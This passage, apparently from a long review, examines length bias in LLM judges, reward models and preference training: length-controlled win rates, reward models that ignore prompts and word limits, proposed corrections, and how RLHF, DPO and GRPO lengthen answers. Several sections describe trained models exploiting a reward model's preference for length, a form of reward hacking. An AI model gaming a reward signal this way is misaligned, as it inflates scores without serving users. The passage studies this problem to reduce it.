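The bands are also too wide for the shortest answers. The reply "Jupiter" and a 190-word paragraph about the planet both fall into the first band. This may be why concise answers lost about 70 percent of the comparisons even after matching.

Matching is more useful for checking whether training improved a model or only lengthened its answers. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimization, which made the answers about 40 percent longer. For the smallest model, the win rate rose by 4.7 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 3.2 points with matching. For the largest, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement remained when answers were compared with references of similar length.

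### Does the correction remove real quality?

If a model's answers are longer because they explain more, correcting for length removes some of the credit for the explanations. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked solution can make an answer both longer and better.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how a regression could go wrong in this way. Six AI judges scored answers against a list of points that a good answer should cover. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with rank correlations typically between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, and the two families' average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The judges were rewarding coverage, and among answers to the same question, those that covered more points were usually longer.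 A regression that included length but not coverage could have attributed the effect of coverage to length bias and marked down the more complete answers.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) changed the lengths directly. In its original pairs, the better answer was almost always longer. The researchers then had a model write new versions in which the better answer was shorter, and its win rate among human raters fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. The average of the two figures, 57.0 percent, estimates the win rate if length favored neither answer. By that estimate, about a third of the better answer's original 20-point lead over 50 percent remained. The other two-thirds was associated with length, but the researchers acknowledge that some of it may have come from useful analysis that the shorter versions left out.

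Votes alone can't show whether formatting merely impresses voters or helps them read. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, found a correlation of −0.98 between how heavily a model formatted its answers and how its rating changed under style control. The correction was clearly working as designed, but heavily formatted models would lose rating points the same way in either case.

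There is a good case for the correction, at least when the judge is an AI. In the test by Dubois and colleagues, one sentence asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw score from 50 to 64.3 percent. Anyone using the model could add that sentence, so the increase is little help in choosing a model. A better model should also make better use of the same number of words. Chatbot Arena's voters favor longer answers too, so if correcting the AI judge for length does bring its ranking closer to theirs, the judge had probably been favoring length more than they do, in which case at least part of what the correction removed was bias.

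The reply is weaker for human votes, because there is no independent ranking to check the corrected one against. It makes sense to publish both the raw and controlled scores, as Arena does, because they suit different purposes. The controlled score is better for a developer who wants to know whether a new training method improved a model's writing rather than its length. Someone who will read the answers at whatever length the model writes them may learn more from the raw score. If the two differ sharply, length or something that goes with it affected the result, but the scores alone don't show whether it was useful.

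A good length-controlled score also doesn't prove that developers have removed length bias from training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, on a fixed set of answers, win rates can look the same whether a correction to the reward succeeded, went too far or pushed the model toward another habit, such as sounding confident.

The score also doesn't show whether an answer was the right length. If two equally good models each answer the planet question with 200 words, each wins half the time, even if the user wanted one word. The same problem arises when a user asks for brevity. Mixtral's corrected scores were nearly the same whether Dubois and colleagues had asked it to be concise or verbose. The correction was designed to do this, but it means the score would have been much the same if Mixtral had ignored the request to be concise.

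Measuring whether models obey length instructions requires a different test. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) added a word limit to AlpacaEval's prompts, set at the length of the shortest of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large had given without one. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 46.1 percent of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37.0 percent and Mistral Large 17.6 percent. Their length-controlled win rates on the original benchmark were 50.0, 40.4 and 32.7 percent, so the model with the highest win rate also exceeded the limit most often. Default length doesn't fully explain the difference, because Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large wrote answers of almost the same average length on the original prompts, yet Claude exceeded the limit about twice as often.

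## Length bias inside reward models

Raters' slight preference for longer answers can carry over into the reward models trained on their choices. This preference may also help explain why assistants stay wordy when asked to be brief, depending on how the reward models use the prompt.

### Scoring answers without the question

Cai and colleagues tested whether reward models use the prompt at all. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on human comparisons from OpenAssistant. Half started from pretrained models and half from "instruct" versions, which had already learned to follow instructions. They then tested the models on held-out pairs with the original prompt, with the words "empty prompt" in its place, or with a prompt from another conversation.

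With the right prompt, the reward models agreed with the human choice 56 to 64 percent of the time. Agreement was about the same with a blank prompt (58 to 65 percent) and with the wrong prompt (56 to 64 percent). When the prompt was changed, each model still chose the same answer in 85 to 92 percent of pairs.

A person could also beat chance on this test, since a garbled answer looks worse than a clear one whatever the question. So the result shows that the reward models made little use of the prompt, but not what they used instead. To find out, Cai and colleagues sorted the pairs by length for three of the models. When two answers differed by more than 50 words, the models picked the longer one about 80 to 96 percent of the time, whichever answer people had preferred.

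The raters picked the longer answer in only about 60 percent of all pairs, while the reward models picked it much more often. A small bonus for length could produce this gap, because a reward model picks whichever answer scores higher, so the bonus decides every pair in which nothing else outweighs it.

To separate quality from length, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, so that the answer people had preferred was longer in one version and shorter in the other. A program that always picked the longer answer would score 50 percent on these pairs, and the reward models scored 54 to 61 percent. Twenty volunteers, told to ignore length and format, agreed with the labels on 90.5 percent of a sample of these pairs.

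### Ignoring a stated limit

Cai and colleagues next added a length limit to the prompt, such as "Answer the following instruction using 50 words or less." They took two rewrites of the same winning answer and set the limit between their lengths, so both suited the question but only one kept to the limit. The six reward models chose that one 49 to 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

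This result is slightly surprising for models that prefer length. If every limit were a maximum, a model that always picked the longer answer would score zero. Cai and colleagues also define minimum limits ("50 words or more"), and such a model would score exactly 50 percent on an even mix of the two. But they describe the test's construction only for maximum limits. If the test contained only maximums, the models must have had little preference between two versions of the same answer, or have followed the limit just often enough to offset their preference. Either way, they didn't reliably give the higher score to the answer that kept to the limit.

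This finding matters more than the length bias itself for explaining why assistants stay wordy when asked to be brief. A reward model could favor longer answers on ordinary prompts and still prefer shorter ones when a user sets a limit, but these models did not reliably respond to requests about length.

Suppose an assistant keeps to word limits 99 percent of the time, and the reward model scores the longer answer 0.4 higher whether or not the prompt sets a limit. At β = 0.1, the formula for the trained policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 55, with or without a limit. The assistant would then keep to limits only about 64 percent of the time. If the reward model instead scored the shorter answer 0.4 higher when the prompt set a limit, the same training would make the assistant keep to limits more than 99 percent of the time.

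The experiments suggest that real training can do less damage than this. Cai and colleagues also trained assistants directly on the same comparisons, using direct preference optimization. Two that started from instruct models obeyed 88 and 90 percent of maximum length limits, while two that started from pretrained models obeyed 6 and 14 percent. The instruct models had presumably learned to follow limits earlier, and the new comparisons didn't erase the skill. Comparisons that never mention length limits may therefore neither teach an assistant to follow them nor make it forget how.

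The test also covered only numerical limits. A reward model that ignores "50 words or less" might still respond to "be concise", which doesn't require counting.

### One answer under two prompts

Cai and colleagues tried to fix length bias by adding limits to the training prompts and teaching the reward model to prefer whichever answer kept to them. They extended the method from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*. Their reward models picked the answer that kept to the limit 85 to 95 percent of the time, but most were no better at judging quality, scoring 50 to 63 percent on the rewritten pairs. The models learned the limits about as well when the researchers removed the question and left only the limit.

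Assistants trained directly on such data learned to write far too little. Given limits that averaged 180 words, one 8-billion-parameter assistant wrote answers that averaged 35. GPT-4o preferred these answers to the starting model's only 1 percent of the time.

Cai and colleagues' own remedy, response-conditioned modeling, keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. Suppose raters preferred an 80-word answer to a 120-word one. For the 80-word answer, the researchers add a limit it breaks, such as "50 words or less", to a copy of the prompt and train the reward model to score the answer higher under the original prompt. For the 120-word answer, they add a limit it meets, such as "150 words or less", and train the model to score the answer higher under the prompt with the limit. They also keep the ordinary comparisons between answers in the training data.

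Let x be the original prompt, x₁ the prompt with the broken limit and x₂ the prompt with the limit that the answer meets. If y_w is the answer raters preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the extra training minimizes the average of

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x₁, y_w)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, y_l) − r(x, y_l)),

where λ sets the weight of the second term.

Each term compares the same answer's scores under two prompts, so a simple bonus for length cancels out. If the score is r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c × length(y), subtracting r(x₁, y_w) from r(x, y_w) removes c × length(y_w). The reward model can reduce the loss only by scoring the answer differently when the prompt changes.

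The reward model needs both terms to learn the right response. If it trained only on broken limits, it could learn to lower the score whenever a prompt contains a limit. When Cai and colleagues left out either term, the models picked the answer within the limit only 33 to 46 percent of the time.

With both terms, they picked it 85 to 93 percent of the time, and their accuracy on the rewritten pairs rose to between 70 and 73 percent. The researchers also raised the limit step by step on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. A limit that both answers meet, or that both break, shouldn't affect which is better, so the gap between their scores should widen only when the shorter answer meets the limit and the longer one breaks it. The response-conditioned models showed this pattern, but in the models trained directly on limits, the gap didn't return to its original size.

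The cancellation explains why the models learned to follow limits, but not why they became better judges of quality when the prompt set no limit, since the extra pairs did not directly discourage a length bonus. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning to perceive length explicitly keeps a model from relying on it implicitly, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The improvement in quality judgments also depended on the training data. It was 10 to 17 points with OpenAssistant comparisons but only 3 to 6 points on the same tests with HH-RLHF, another collection of human comparisons.

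The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, although two-fifths of the extra pairs produced over 60 percent of the improvement. A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant averaged 597 words per answer after training with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, and 277 with a response-conditioned one. Its win rate against the starting model rose from 40 to 49 percent. But GPT-4o judged those comparisons under instructions that listed conciseness as a criterion, so part of the gain may reflect the shorter answers.

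### Other remedies and what they cost

Most other remedies try to make the score independent of length. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to track length and the other to capture quality without correlating with length. Developers then discard the length output and train the assistant on the quality output. Cai and colleagues object that training two outputs together can be unstable, and that removing a linear correlation doesn't guarantee that the quality score is independent of length.

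In tests by Cai and colleagues, ODIN scored 56 to 68 percent on the rewritten pairs, usually better than ordinary training but below the response-conditioned models. It did little to help reward models judge whether answers followed length limits. In the five cases reported, ODIN models picked the answer that kept to the limit 49 to 58 percent of the time. This is to be expected when length is removed from the score, since a reward model that ignored length couldn't tell whether an answer broke a limit. Reducing length bias therefore doesn't necessarily make a reward model better at recognizing when an answer is too long for the user.

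Developers can also change the training data. Counterfactual augmentation adds pairs of answers like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, in which one answer is a wordier rewrite of the other. If the wordier answer is labeled as worse, the reward model learns not to reward the padding. This requires a rewriter that can add words without adding information or mistakes. The reward model could also learn to penalize long answers in general if the data contain no cases where the longer answer is better.

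Post-hoc calibration adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate how the average score changes with length across many answers and subtract that trend. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a small additional model to learn a curved relationship between length and score, because 50 extra words may matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Calibration takes little compute, but both methods assume that the trend reflects bias rather than a real advantage of longer answers.

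*One Bias After Another* found a further problem with the calibration method. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, and five reward models scored them. Across all answers, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and for four of the five models, longer answers tended to score lower after calibration.

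The overall correlation between length and reward can differ from the correlation within a prompt because some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to receive higher scores. Subtracting the overall trend then penalizes longer answers even on prompts where the reward model had no length bias. The correlation within a prompt is more relevant to training because the comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

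The same researchers proposed a correction inside the reward model. Before it calculates a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over long correct answers, subtract its average over short correct answers, and scale the difference to obtain a direction p that represents length. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

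This requires some example answers but no retraining. It reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a finished reward model, and it treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as possible sources of bias alongside length.

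Removing a reward model's preference for length can do harm when longer answers are better, such as when a user asks for a full explanation. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) examined prompts on which raters favored the longer answer. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, balancing the lengths in the training data and using separate outputs for length and quality each weakened the link between length and score, but also reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on those prompts.

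### Which reward models still favor length

By 2026, several of the best open reward models had the opposite problem on some tasks. *One Bias After Another* tested five models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution, a concise correct one and a longer correct one, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. The researchers used a language model to produce the longer solutions by expanding the concise ones without changing their answers.

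A reward model that measured correctness should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often at either length. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution higher, and how removing the length direction from the model's internal representation changed that rate.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Verbose correct, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
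| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The oldest model, which OpenAssistant built on DeBERTa in 2023, did no better than chance when the solutions were about equally long. It chose the correct solution far more often when that solution was much longer, so it was apparently responding to length. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* attributes the drop in accuracy to over-correction.

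Some of the drop may be reasonable, since the expanded solutions could be tedious to read and padding may have introduced errors. But a tedious correct solution is still better than a wrong one, and AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 81 percent to little better than chance.

On RewardBench2, a general benchmark, all four newer reward models still gave longer answers higher scores on average. Their correlations between length and score ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, however, the newer models' average correlations were only −0.06 to 0.13. An average near zero can hide a preference for long answers on some prompts and short ones on others.

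Results on opinion questions suggest that the preference does vary in this way. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two Skywork reward models and four AI judges on questions about values, such as whether family is important. The concise answers averaged 49 words and the verbose ones 218. When given no information about the user, five of the six models tended to prefer the verbose answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the concise ones. Skywork models can therefore favor length on opinion questions but penalize it on questions that involve a calculation.

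A reward model can score a short answer to a simple factual question above longer ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 that scored several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The model scored "Rome" highest, above "It is Rome" and a version that added the nickname "The Eternal City". This is one example from a reward model with an unusual training method, but it shows that adding a fact, even a true one, does not always raise the score.

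### Do current reward models notice requests?

Cai and colleagues' finding that reward models ignored length limits might not hold for newer models or other kinds of request. Ghate and colleagues found that reward models responded somewhat to a description of the user, including whether the user liked concise or verbose answers. Describing either the user's preferred style or their values improved the models' choices by about 12 points on average. When one answer matched the user's preferred style and another matched their values, all six models chose the style match more often, by an average of about 33 points. The models performed similarly on length and the other kinds of style, apart from a small drop on warmth.

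So reward models and AI judges can use a stated preference about style. This task was easier than checking a word limit because the verbose answers were over four times as long as the concise ones, so the models could tell them apart without counting words. A description of someone's general preferences also differs from an instruction in the prompt, which may compete with several other instructions.

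*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows an instruction better. It contains 842 instructions with requirements for things such as numbers, format, content and style, and people checked whether the answers met them. To limit other differences between answers, all the answers to any one instruction came from the same model, and annotators removed pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality.

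Wen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when a judge orders every pair correctly and 0 when it does no better than chance. The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored 0.133, which corresponds to ordering roughly 57 of every 100 pairs correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model used as a judge, reached 0.513, or about 76 pairs in 100.

Skywork-Llama-8B is the same reward model that showed little preference for longer answers to a given prompt, and it led the RewardBench2 leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* tested it. A reward model can therefore do well on general comparisons and show little length bias, yet often fail to identify which answer followed the instructions. But Wen and colleagues don't report results for brevity requests separately. General language models checked numerical and formatting requirements more accurately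 than requirements involving style or social context, so an average over all instructions may understate how well judges handle a clear word limit.

To find out whether a reward model responds to "be brief", researchers could score the same short and long answers with and without the request and calculate

Δ = [r(x + "be brief", short) − r(x + "be brief", long)] − [r(x, short) − r(x, long)].

A positive Δ would mean that the request for brevity shifted the scores toward the short answer. The short answer would score higher only if Δ were larger than any lead the long answer had without the request. If the long answer normally scored 0.4 higher and Δ were 0.3, the long answer would still score 0.1 higher.

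Results from small open models are limited evidence about commercial assistants. The accuracies that Cai and colleagues report are consistent with an evaluation set of 368 pairs. Given how they divided their data, that means each ordinary reward model probably learned from only about 2,300 comparisons, whereas OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to build InstructGPT in 2022. A reward model trained on only a few thousand comparisons may rely on an easy clue such as length. A larger model trained on many comparisons that include length limits might learn to follow them without any special method.

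Commercial developers can also check length without a dedicated reward model. A program can count words, and a strong general model can check an answer against each instruction separately. When Wen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a checklist of this kind, it reached a correlation of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. The open models show that ordinary preference training can produce reward models that don't account for length requests. Leading developers rarely publish their reward models or the mix of signals they use, so it is unclear whether those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini have the same problem.

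## How training turns a length bias into longer answers

A reward model's preference for long answers affects users only if the assistant learns to write them. Researchers had noticed for years that answers got longer during reinforcement learning, but most dismissed this as a quirk of the algorithm. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the apparent improvement from training came from length alone.

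### Three datasets and a reward for length

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the rejected one came from a prompt that asked for something unhelpful. For each set, they trained a reward model and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

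| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

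To measure how much of the gain didn't depend on length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers.

The 2 percent figure is imprecise because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. When the researchers tripled the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15 percent. On Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so the model could gain less reward by lengthening them.

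Some of the longer answers were better. When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before training. Afterward it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then discussed each of the other options. But when asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model originally gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory. After training, it wrote a paragraph that covered medical conditions, and it concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

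Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|.

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of that length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. AI judges rated the resulting assistants about as highly as those trained on a learned reward, as the last two rows of the table show.

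To check whether the judges simply preferred longer answers, the researchers also had the starting model write eight answers to each question and took the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers. The assistant trained for length won 56 percent with shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, so the training must have changed their content too. The researchers suggest that the penalty for diverging from the starting model kept the assistant from padding its answers with repetition, which that model would rarely write, and so pushed it toward fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, the assistant's answers averaged 167 tokens and won 53 percent.

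Rewarding length can therefore produce some real improvement. More worryingly, the learned reward models, trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, did no better than a formula that counts tokens, at least according to AI judges.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues next tried to keep answers short, first by changing the reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, tripling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, rescaling the rewards, and leaving long answers out of training each cut the average from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. AI judges preferred these shorter answers to the 230-token ones 45 to 49 percent of the time, so much of the added length had done little to improve the answers. Subtracting points for length on WebGPT or Stack failed because the reward stopped improving. In every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's.

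Changing the reward model had larger but less consistent effects. One method discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this left the reward model barely better than chance, at 52.6 percent accuracy. On RLCD the correlation between reward and length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. But on Stack it fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the assistant trained on this reward averaged 148 tokens per answer, down from 203 before that training. AI judges preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily trained assistant 57 percent of the time.

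Another method added pairs that taught the reward model to prefer an answer to the question asked over an answer to a different question. This weakened the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. But a reward model that looks less biased on a test can still produce a wordier assistant. On RLCD, the assistant's answers were 112 tokens long with this method and 94 with ordinary training.

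### The same growth in a newer model

Reinforcement learning still lengthens the answers of more recent models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from Arena's users, with the models' separate reasoning mode off. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They compared ordinary GRPO with Group Relative Reward Rescaling, their version that changes the reward.

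| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard. Training with the rescaled reward left their length almost unchanged and produced a slightly higher score, so the extra 1,172 tokens weren't needed for the improvement. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training nearly tripled the length of the smaller model's answers and lowered its score.

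*One Bias After Another* tested Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model used in these runs, and found little preference for length among answers to the same prompt. The assistant's answers may have grown longer because the reward model still favors length on some prompts, or because training leads the assistant to write kinds of answers that the tests didn't include.

The new method multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

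R̂ = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄).

Here R is the original reward on a scale from 0 to 1, ℓ is the answer's length, and ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. A question that needs a long explanation therefore allows longer answers at the same penalty than a question that needs a single word. With α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose, an answer of average length keeps 75 percent of its reward, and an answer half that length keeps 86 percent.

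The multiplication gives a bad answer little credit for being short. Halving the length of an average-length answer adds about 0.10 to its rescaled reward if its original reward was 0.9, but only 0.01 if it was 0.1. If training instead subtracted a fixed amount per token, both answers would gain equally, and the assistant could make up for worse answers by writing shorter ones. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty reduced the quality reward at every strength they tried.

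They also limited the size of the penalty so that training wouldn't discourage good answers of typical length. They looked for the largest α at which an answer with the group's best reward and average length would almost never count as below average.

### Causes outside the reward model

An assistant can learn to be wordy from the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, even if its reward model has no length bias. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a pretrained Llama model's answers to 50 school mathematics problems averaged 289 characters. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, they averaged 426, close to the training answers' average of 457. Further training on 9,000 preference comparisons raised the average only to 446. When the researchers skipped the examples and used 10,000 comparisons alone, the answers averaged 568 characters and often rambled. In this case, training on good examples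 first kept the preference training from lengthening the answers much.

Fine-tuning on long examples can make a model write more. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), models fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest answers in a public dataset wrote more than models fine-tuned on the whole set. The examples may also limit how long a model's answers can get. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) describes earlier evidence that a model rarely writes more than the longest answers in its fine-tuning data, where only about 0.1 percent of answers exceed 2,000 words.

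Developers can use this to make models brief. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data company DatologyAI used concise, correct examples to train models that answer questions about images. The paper's figures imply that the 4-billion-parameter version used roughly half as many tokens as the same model trained on the original data. It was also 14 points more accurate, but the curated data differed in more than length, so brevity may not explain the gain.

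Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it can also lengthen answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used it to train a small model on two sets of human comparisons, one of conversations and one of summaries. The preferred answers were on average only 5 and 8 percent longer than the rejected ones, yet the trained model's answers were about twice as long as either. With the conversation data, most of the growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the comparisons.

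Park and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in reward on answers the trained model wrote. They concluded that the model was exploiting a length bias that appeared only outside its training data.

Some of that correlation follows from arithmetic. The implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. When the trained model writes the text, those terms are positive on average because the model tends to pick tokens that training made more likely. Longer answers therefore get more implicit reward even if the model has learned no preference for length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also offers a proof that the DPO objective is sensitive to length. The altered objective it proposes produced answers 10 to 40 percent shorter.

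The remedy that Park and colleagues propose adds one term to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

The term α(|y_w| − |y_l|) attributes part of a longer answer's win to its length, so the model learns less from that win. With α = 0.01, a preferred answer 50 tokens shorter than its rival has about 1.6 times as much influence at the start of training as one 50 tokens longer. Adding the term kept answers near their original length. With GPT-4 as judge, the corrected models had win rates up to 20 percent higher than ordinary DPO models that wrote equally long answers.

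A third cause is how some algorithms average over tokens. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage (a score standardized relative to the group) of −1. If one has 100 tokens and the other 400, the penalty per token is 0.01 for the first and 0.0025 for the second, so training discourages the longer answer less. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones, so the overall effect depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

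Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so no reward model could have favored length. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. With a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, the growth leveled off, and wrong answers on the test problems became much shorter. Dr. GRPO removed both the division by length and an adjustment that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the division. But in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, as the explanation predicts.

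These results mostly concern worked reasoning. If a model reasons at length before replying, the flaw could lengthen its reasoning without making the visible answer longer.

### Telling the causes apart

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source programs for reinforcement learning, although the algorithm those programs were supposed to implement doesn't include it. One was TRL, the package that Singhal and colleagues had used, so some of the growth in length that Singhal and colleagues attributed to reward models might have come from the code.

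Two of their experiments suggest that the code wasn't the main cause. The balanced reward model on Stack led to shorter answers under the same algorithm. They also trained a reward model on comparisons about harmlessness, where a brief refusal often wins. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training on them didn't lengthen answers. Cai and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since their altered reward model more than halved the length of an assistant's answers. These experiments changed only the reward, so they are the best evidence that a reward model's bias can make an assistant wordy.

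The evidence on DPO is weaker. Singhal and colleagues also tried it on their three datasets, and answers grew on all three, but less than with a reward model. On WebGPT, answers reached 164 tokens with DPO, compared with 230 with a reward model. The comparisons themselves favored longer answers, so these results don't show how much of the growth came from DPO's objective. A cleaner test would apply DPO to comparisons in which length gave no advantage.

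A remedy that works doesn't identify the cause either, because a length penalty can shorten answers whether they grew because of the reward model, the averaging or the examples. The rescaled reward kept Qwen3-8B brief, but this doesn't prove that Skywork-Llama-8B had favored long answers. Li and colleagues' GRPO formula doesn't divide by length, so the averaging is a less likely cause, provided their code matches the formula.

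Developers could learn more about the cause by checking which answers grow longer and when. If the reward model favors length, the longer answers to a given prompt should tend to score higher during training. If the averaging is responsible, most of the growth should be in low-scoring answers. If the cause is supervised fine-tuning, the assistant should already be wordy before preference training begins. Outsiders can rarely run these checks on commercial assistants, because the checks require access to the intermediate models and the scores.

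### What a length penalty can change besides length

Removing the pressure toward length can also change an assistant in ways that nobody intended. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and Skywork-Llama-8B, and subtracted a penalty for length:

R̃(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · tokens(y)/100.

They trained for 600 steps with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, repeating each setting four times. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the largest penalty (λ = 8).

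| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

On the third measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model must answer in its own words. Neither accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, nor the model's tendency to give in when a user disagreed changed significantly. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the damage.

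Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias pushes the assistant toward another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because they didn't remove the reward for confidence to see whether the effect disappeared. The drop in accuracy may also have other causes. A small model that writes less has less room to work toward an answer, and a penalty of this size may have outweighed quality. The penalty was also the subtracted kind, which Li and colleagues found to reduce quality.

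Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers, but a reward corrected for length bias then trains an assistant that writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the fixed set can't show what this training will do. They use a simple case in which answers vary only in length, confidence and quality. The reward is the sum of all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length from the sum.

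Before the correction, training increased length and any other trait that tended to accompany it in the starting model's answers. The correction removes this effect, which changes average confidence by −ρ_c/β and average quality by −ρ_q/β, where ρ_c and ρ_q are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. The table covers four possible starting models, with β = 1.

| ρ_c | ρ_q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
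|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
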